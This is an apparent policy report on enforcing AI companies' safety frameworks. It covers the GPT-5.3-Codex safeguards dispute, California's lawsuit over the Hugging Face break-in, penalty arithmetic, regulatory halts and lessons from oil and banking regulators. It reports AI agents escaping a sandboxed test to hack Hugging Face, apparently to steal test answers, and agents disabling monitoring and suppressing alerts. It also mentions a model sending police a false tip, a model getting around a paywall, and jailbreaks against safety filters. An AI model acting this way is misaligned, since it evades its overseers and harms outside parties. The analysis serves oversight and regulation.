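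How deep an audit must go depends on what the public wants to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. A limited audit could establish whether a company published its test results on time. To establish that nobody had hidden a dangerous result, an auditor would need original logs, confidential interviews and a way to confirm that the records were complete. OpenAI's pilots offer parts of this, but the company still controls whom Apollo can interview.

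Companies can pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign each developer an auditor for several years, so that a company could not replace an auditor that found a breach. The state would also need the full report, because a company that can redact the findings before officials see them still partly controls the auditor.

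A public authority that can require a company to change its framework should decide how much risk the public must accept. An auditor should not make that decision, even if it is independent.

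## What happened when companies were accused of breaking their own frameworks?

Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so in 2026 outsiders had to judge from OpenAI's own publications whether it had followed its framework. Critics twice accused the company of breaking the framework, first over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February and then over the Hugging Face break-in in July. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, but no court has ruled on either dispute.

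### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists several protections for a model at that level, including safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or otherwise works against their intentions.

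Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The group argued that the release violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, called the case a possible first test of the law.

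The argument was about one row of a table in the framework. The row lists the risk in one column and the safeguards in another, and the words OpenAI relied on appear only in the risk column.

| Where the words appear | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
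| Framework, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| OpenAI's reading in February | The safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, with no human directing it. OpenAI said the safeguards were not required because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the model's system card, OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

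The layout of the table gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the only risk in that row about a model escaping OpenAI's controls begins with "in conjunction with". But the safeguards column sets its own conditions, limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, and it does not mention autonomy. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition, that column was the obvious place to include it.

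The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one, though the text is open to dispute. Before the dispute began, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the row as the Midas Project later did, but qualified its reading with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity and accused OpenAI of using the claim to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

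### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, but it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards.

The evidence was mixed on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could run a long operation alone. It had failed every multi-stage attack in Irregular's tests, which suggests that it could not yet do so. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, it kept making progress through attacks with many steps, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already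 topped public rankings for completing tasks alone.

OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but there it treated the lack of proof as a reason not to act. If it had taken the same precaution with autonomy, the disputed safeguards would have applied. A framework can prevent this kind of choice by specifying what the company must do when it has no adequate test.

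Whether or not the safeguards were required, OpenAI came close to conceding that it lacked them. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system only reviewed the models' actions after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require.

Evidence also suggested that the safeguards against misuse were weak, though the Midas Project's complaint did not concern them. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and found six against one of OpenAI's main filters. AISI developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it got prohibited answers to 78 percent of the requests in a test set. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected to detect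 and stop people who used such methods. A regulator would struggle to prove otherwise, since the framework does not specify how much protection is sufficient. Proving that a required safeguard was missing would be much easier.

### What a regulator could have done

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

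An investigator could have asked for records that outsiders could not see. If the Safety Advisory Group had discussed autonomy before the release and applied the narrower reading, OpenAI would have had a good answer to the charge. That answer would look like an excuse if staff had first planned to install the safeguards and adopted the narrower reading only when they ran out of time. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, so it matters when OpenAI realised this.

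Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, and a judge may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear promise. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by adding one sentence to its framework before the release, since SB 53 lets a company publish such a change up to 30 days after making it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

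Disclosure worked in this case. OpenAI described the ambiguity and the limits of its monitoring in the system card, and the critics based their case on that description. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project and is not a neutral observer, but no law now in force in the United States creates such a body.

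### The Hugging Face break-in

Over a weekend in July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on these models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the time that the agents were trying to steal the test answers.

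OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It later said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

The break-in revived the February dispute. The agents had worked for days without human direction, so Johnston argued that the misalignment safeguards must now apply even under OpenAI's reading of its framework, and he asked where they were.

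OpenAI could still argue that its framework did not require these safeguards during the test in which the agents escaped. The framework requires them for "large-scale internal deployment", and a company might not count a test as deployment. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are much easier to check than the old ones because they set response times that an inspector with the logs could measure. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the rules cover every test that involves tools and every training run in which a model learns by trial and error with tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying conduct. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another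 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Had the models reached the Critical threshold?

Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have crossed the Critical threshold, which is above High. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify as Critical in two ways, and the break-in fits one better than the other.

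| Route to Critical | What fits | What is open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, with no human help | The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, and nobody directed them | Whether the flaw was serious enough, and whether the targets count as "many" or "critical" |
| Devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | The agents escaped, reached the internet and entered another company's servers while pursuing the goal of a test | Whether the method was new, and how well defended the targets were |

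Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the Critical threshold, but he accepted that "all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI might argue, for example, that a Critical model must also be able to take control of the core of an operating system. But "all severity levels" appears only in the first route to the threshold. The second route has no severity test, and OpenAI itself had called the incident "unprecedented".

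A better objection is that the thresholds describe a single model, while hundreds of agents carried out this attack together. A large group may succeed where one agent would fail. But a company that runs many agents together needs thresholds for what they can do as a group, because that is the danger the public faces.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On 7 August it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed at the High level. It did not name the unreleased model that had taken part in the break-in or explain how the incident had affected either rating. Only OpenAI could settle the question. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders make the final decision.

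In the same August post, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It had acted on internal tests of Astra within days, but had not publicly changed the rating of the models that had attacked a real company.

The Astra case also raised the question of what a duty to "halt" development requires. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls, but other work on the model continued. On 18 August, some training runs and tests already met the new requirements, while a significant number remained on hold. If the duty had already begun, a partial pause is hard to reconcile with the words "halt further development".

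OpenAI could defend itself in two ways. First, the framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had reached it until 1 September. Second, the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had described new safeguards by then. Read literally, the framework's most demanding promise lapses once the company has written down a standard it considers high enough. The framework separately requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which again raises the problem of defining "sufficiently".

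The first defence also shows how much the standard of proof matters. If OpenAI had treated its doubt about the Critical level the way it treated its doubt about the High level in February, it would have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, were among the first officials to respond. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the kind of tests that had led to the break-in until it could run them safely. In their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), they suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. None of the fifteen states has a law like SB 53, so the attorneys general had to rely on general statutes.

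California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. His office, the California Department of Justice, subpoenaed the company around the end of that month. Bonta could also draw on an earlier agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reported that he had approved the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 on binding terms, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI would need the state's consent to change those terms, whereas it can rewrite its own framework alone.

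On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
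- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The state's case covers much more than the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

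Bonta says the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

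OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

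Pusateri is right about other companies, as the incidents at Anthropic show, and a court might ask why California sued only one developer. But OpenAI's precautions were not necessarily reasonable just because other developers had the same problem. If every developer tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, the industry's usual practice was too weak.

The nuisance claim may be harder for the state to win. Public nuisance law traditionally deals with harms such as pollution and blocked roads, and courts disagree about how far to extend it. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker.

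California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties could reach $400,000. California courts have sometimes instead counted one violation for each person a misleading statement reached. If the court did so here and the statements reached a million people, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

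A court order may therefore matter more than the penalties. It could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests, and OpenAI could not relax those requirements by editing its framework. But Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and by then OpenAI had already released Astra, a model it rated as more dangerous.

The state also had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, with half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

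### Why SB 53 may not reach the break-in

Press accounts of the 31-page complaint, including AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), do not mention SB 53. The state could still use that law indirectly, because a practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state would first have to prove a violation of SB 53, and the break-in does not clearly fall under that law.

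The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and no reported catastrophic damage, so it could count as a critical safety incident only under the law's deception clause. But an agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone, especially if nobody was monitoring it.

The agents that suppressed alerts inside OpenAI come closer to the definition, since they interfered directly with monitoring. The state would still need evidence that they did it deceptively and that the risk of a catastrophe had risen. If OpenAI reported any of its 80 incidents under SB 53, the public would not know, because those reports are confidential.

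If the state claimed that OpenAI broke its own framework, it would have to deal with the arguments about "in conjunction with", "large-scale internal deployment" and "all severity levels". It does not need to win those arguments under the two claims reported so far, because it can argue that OpenAI misled the public and endangered others regardless of what the framework required. General law is therefore useful against a developer with a vague framework, but the court must decide for itself what safe testing requires.

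### Disputes at other companies

Four days before California sued, four non-profits brought their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic model allegedly sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got around a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia.

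Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They must usually show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be difficult for groups that were not attacked by an AI agent.

Gallagher describes earlier disputes over the wording of frameworks, including one about Google. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had been running on a new model all along. That is an inference, and Google's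 additional evaluations may have been enough to keep its promise.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit of 50 percent on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with a model that acts on its own. Because the limit was numerical, the model had clearly exceeded it, and xAI could dispute only which models it covered. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the state could not have penalised xAI under it.

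Anthropic's approach could make such accusations much harder to bring. According to Gallagher, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. The compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If California accepts the compliance framework as Anthropic's legal framework, the company could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating its legal duty to follow its framework. The state could act under SB 53 only if Anthropic had also misled the public, for example by claiming to follow the policy when it did not.

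## What would make enforcement work?

A legal duty changes what a developer does only if the authorities can define a breach, detect it, prove it, stop it before it does serious harm, and impose a penalty that outweighs what the developer gains from it. If a state can prove a breach but can fine the developer only $1 million, for instance, the developer may treat the fine as a business expense.

### Defining a breach

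Some breaches take little judgment to recognise, such as failing to publish a framework or to monitor a test. A duty to take "reasonable" measures is harder to apply, because courts often look at what other companies do. Lawfare makes this point about a different California AI law. A developer that tests models without monitoring can argue that its rivals do the same, so the duty may bring the worst companies up to the usual standard without giving anyone a reason to exceed it. An agency can raise the standard by issuing guidance, for example on how often a safeguard may fail.

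Guidance makes a breach easier to define but also weakens the duty. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulators often state or imply that a company that followed their guidance and still failed only has to correct the failure going forward. An absolute duty then becomes something like due diligence, which the paper places above reasonable care but well below an absolute obligation. That is probably acceptable for most duties on frontier developers, who can guarantee that someone is monitoring a test but not that the model will never escape the test environment.

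A precise definition can also leave out dangerous incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, called the gap a mistake. The law's incident definitions mostly depend on death or injury. Lawmakers could instead define more breaches by the company's conduct, such as running a hacking test without isolation or monitoring. The company controls its conduct, and an inspector can check it before anyone gets hurt.

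### Detecting a breach

Many AI rules name no way to detect violations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found this in 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions it counted. Lawmakers have four main tools, which differ most in what they reveal before a model reaches the public.

| Tool | What it can reveal in training and internal use | Main weakness |
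|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Escapes, thefts and sabotage that the company has noticed | A company cannot report what it has missed |
| Whistleblowers | Skipped tests, ignored warnings and pressure from managers | Employees risk their careers, and many lack protection |
| Inspections | Unsafe test environments, undeclared training runs and gaps between policy and practice | Inspectors need expertise and may see only a sample |
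| Records | What a model did, who knew about it and who approved the next step | Logs can be incomplete, and someone has to read them |

Incident reporting needs a duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI has asked California to adopt, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the break-in there days later. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident would not have produced an earlier report.

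Official questions can still reveal more than voluntary disclosure. OpenAI admitted 80 losses of control to the state, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California's emergency office also runs a reporting portal for developers and the public (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The portal helps when an AI agent attacks an outsider, but the public can rarely see what happens during training.

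Employees can see safety problems inside a company, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only those with a safety role. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and many ordinary employees. For example, an engineer without a safety role who maintains the test servers might be the first to notice that an agent has reached the internet. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

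Luskin also argues that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the bar for harm too high. The Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing, has no monetary threshold. The criticism is strongest for an employee who sees a danger that breaks no rule, since someone who reports a breach of the company's own framework does not have to show that a catastrophe was possible.

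Luskin's complaint about remedies applies to both groups. SB 53 allows court orders and attorney's fees, but it doesn't specify whether an employee who wins can recover lost wages or other damages. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides for back pay with interest and restored seniority. Dodd-Frank lets the US securities regulator pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A similar reward based on a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career in AI.

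Inspections can uncover what the company does not know or will not admit. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. This method could expose a hidden training run, but an inspector needs the logs and access to the model to learn whether a declared run is dangerous.

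### Proving a breach

Developers hold most of the evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is true, the state had received little detail about the incidents when it sued, despite its subpoena power.

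A statute can reduce this problem by listing the records a developer must keep and setting a deadline for handing them over. For each test, these could include complete logs, the safeguards in place, any alerts and the name of the person who allowed the test to continue. The developer should store them where neither its agents nor the staff involved can alter them. If the developer cannot produce a record and gives no good explanation, the court could presume that the record would have supported the state's case.

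Better records also increase deterrence. If a state discovers 40 percent of breaches and can prove a quarter of those, a company that breaks the rule has a 10 percent chance of being fined. If complete logs let the state prove three-quarters of the breaches it discovers, the chance rises to 30 percent, which raises the expected penalty as much as tripling the fine would.

### How large must a penalty be?

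A penalty deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

p × F > G

A fine deters a breach only if the fine, multiplied by the chance that the company gets caught and has to pay, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. If that chance is 10 percent, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $100,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

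| Penalty | Largest gain it deters at p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, for one violation in California | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million, for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $600 million, 3 percent of revenue, as in the EU | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |

Suppose skipping a month of safety work lets this company launch early and earn an extra $100 million in profit. If the company has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter it, so even the EU's maximum is too small. If the chance is 50 percent, any fine above $200 million is enough. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught.

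*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to India's data protection law and adds the cost of a damaged reputation. In its illustrative example, a company that ignores the law saves 100 million rupees a year but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. At a 15 percent chance of breach and punishment, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, more than five times the saving. Compliance would pay at any chance above 2.9 percent. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion holds when fines are large compared with the cost of compliance. California's maximum fine for one violation is so small that the state would have to raise both the fine and the chance of detection.

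The way a court counts violations can matter as much as the maximum penalty for each one. Suppose a developer releases a model without two safeguards that its framework requires and leaves it on the market for 30 days. A court could count one violation for the release, two for the missing safeguards, 30 for the days, or 60 for two safeguards missing on each of 30 days. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, $2 million, $30 million or $60 million. Counting by the day gives the company a reason to stop quickly, but it works badly for short events. The Hugging Face attack lasted two and a half days. If SB 53 had covered it, the maximum might have been $3 million with a daily count, but $700 million if the court had counted each of the 700 agents.

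A legislature can avoid this lottery by basing the penalty on revenue or on the gain from the breach. But taking away the gain is not enough by itself, because a company with a 10 percent chance of getting caught would still keep nine-tenths of it on average. To deter that company, the court would have to take the gain and add a penalty of more than nine times that amount.

The formula leaves out some losses and some of the reasons companies break rules. A company that loses the trust of banks or hospitals may lose far more than the fine. In the example of the early launch, those other losses would have to exceed $999 million for a $1 million fine to be enough. But customers can react only if they learn of the breach, and they may punish a company that honestly reports its own failure, so relying on reputation can encourage companies to keep quiet about breaches.

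Private lawsuits add another cost, though mainly after harm has occurred. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what they owe. If they are, the threat of lawsuits deters them less.

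Actual fines may also fall well below the maximum. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because no system can prevent every failure. A fine also cannot deter a company from taking a risk it has not noticed, as when OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. But a large enough fine for unmonitored testing could have made it cheaper to monitor the tests.

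Court orders can cost more than either kind of payment. An order that took all of this company's products off the market for a week would cost it about $385 million in revenue. An order can also require specific changes, as California is seeking in its lawsuit.

### Stopping a model in time

A fine usually comes after the danger has passed or the harm has occurred. Court orders and regulatory halts can work sooner, but they are costly if the authorities are wrong.

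| Power | How quickly it can work | If the model was safe | If the model was dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Months or years | The company can recover its money on appeal | The harm may already have happened |
| Court order | Days in an emergency, months for a lasting order | A judge can correct the mistake, usually after hearing both sides | The model may stay in use until the judge acts |
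| Regulator's halt | Hours | Customers lose a useful product before anyone has checked the evidence | The halt can prevent harm if the regulator acts early enough |

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a government can act quickly but also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after release. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government did not explain the specific danger in its letter.

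Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, some much less capable, and all eight could do it. The government lifted the order after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

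This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in showing that its product was safe. If the account is right, the suspension was largely a false alarm, and officials could have discovered this sooner by giving the same task to models already on the market. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

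A regulator could compare the two possible errors with the same reasoning as Learned Hand's formula. Let H be the cost of a halt, D the damage it would prevent if the model is dangerous, and q the chance that the model is dangerous. The halt makes sense if

q × D > H

Suppose a model brings in a fifth of a company's $20 billion annual revenue. An 18-day suspension would cost the company about $200 million in sales. If the possible damage is $1 billion, the suspension makes sense when the chance of that damage is above 20 percent. For possible damage of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. These figures leave out the harm to customers, including security teams that use the model to find and fix flaws. They also hold only if the suspension would prevent the damage, which is doubtful if criminals can use another model instead.

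A shorter halt does less harm, so officials can justify it with weaker evidence. A good law would therefore let officials order a brief emergency halt when a danger is plausible and require stronger evidence for each extension, much as the FRONTIER Act proposes. The government should immediately give the developer its reasons and technical evidence, unless disclosure would create a new danger. The developer can then try to reproduce the problem, and either fix it or show that the officials are mistaken.

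Officials also need a standard for deciding which problems are serious. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. The criteria are useful, but Anthropic is drafting the framework with other companies whose models would be judged under it. The framework also covers only misuse by people, so it would not help a regulator decide when to halt a model whose agents are escaping on their own.

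An order to halt needs a strong penalty for defiance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ignored an order would risk a fine of $10 million a day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If keeping a model online earned it more than $10 million a day in profit, the fine alone would not be enough to deter it. The bill's prison terms for people who wilfully defy an order could deter managers more than the fine.

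### How older regimes performed

Other industries have long written their own safety plans, and these plans have worked better when a regulator could reject them. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain barred operators from running an offshore installation until the regulator had accepted their safety case. Operators must also follow the procedures in it. If an inspector finds a risk of serious injury, they can issue a prohibition notice that stops the work immediately, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the notice.

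No offshore installation in British waters has since had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, and the number of serious oil and gas leaks fell over the following two decades. Safety cases do not account for all of this improvement, because technology and other safety rules improved too. Even after regulators accepted a plan, there was no guarantee that the company would keep following it. Between 2004 and 2007, British inspectors checked machinery as well as documents at nearly 100 installations and found wide differences in how well operators maintained equipment meant to prevent major accidents.

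A plan that nobody reads critically offers much less protection. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, the US regulator had approved BP's oil spill plan for the region. The plan discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. A state that only checks whether an AI framework covers every required topic could approve one that is just as careless.

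Bank stress tests are a closer comparison to dangerous capability evaluations. Regulators describe an imaginary economic crisis and estimate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 large US banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. It later began reviewing the banks' own capital plans every year. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan because of weaknesses in how the bank assessed its risks, even though Citigroup had passed the numerical test. The rejection blocked Citigroup's planned dividend increase, so the Federal Reserve could penalize the bank without waiting for a loss or winning a lawsuit.

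Large US banks held far more capital a decade later, although tighter capital rules also contributed. European tests in 2010 were less demanding. Only seven of 91 banks failed, and Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A weak official test may be worse than none because it gives the public false confidence.

Even good supervision fails if regulators act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, who had detected many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time. The bank had grown quickly and had not yet faced the Federal Reserve's full stress test. AI regulators would have even less time, since models can improve substantially within months.

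### Staff, secrets and changing thresholds

Few governments have given one institution both technical expertise and the power to enforce the law. None of the safety and evaluation institutes covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, including those of Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, has enforcement powers. California's Attorney General, by contrast, can sue, but in late 2025 his office was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

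*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) argues that Britain needs a regulator with significant expertise and the power to supervise companies and take enforcement action. Some developers might cooperate less with testers whose findings could lead to a fine. A legal right of access would make the testers less dependent on developers' cooperation. Alternatively, a separate institute could do the testing, as long as it had to send serious findings to the regulator at once.

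Incident reports alone could occupy a sizeable team. If a state received 1,000 reports a year and each took two working days to assess, it would need about nine full-time staff before it investigated anything in depth. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites reports that developers were examining thousands of possible losses of control. Singer and colleagues list the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. The office could rank cases by urgency using simple criteria, such as whether an agent is still active, has reached outside systems or has disabled monitoring.

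Inspectors must also avoid creating a new security risk. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A government office that stored copies of model weights would give thieves another target. Inspectors can instead work on the company's computers and leave the weights there. They can keep a digital fingerprint of the logs to check later whether anyone has changed them.

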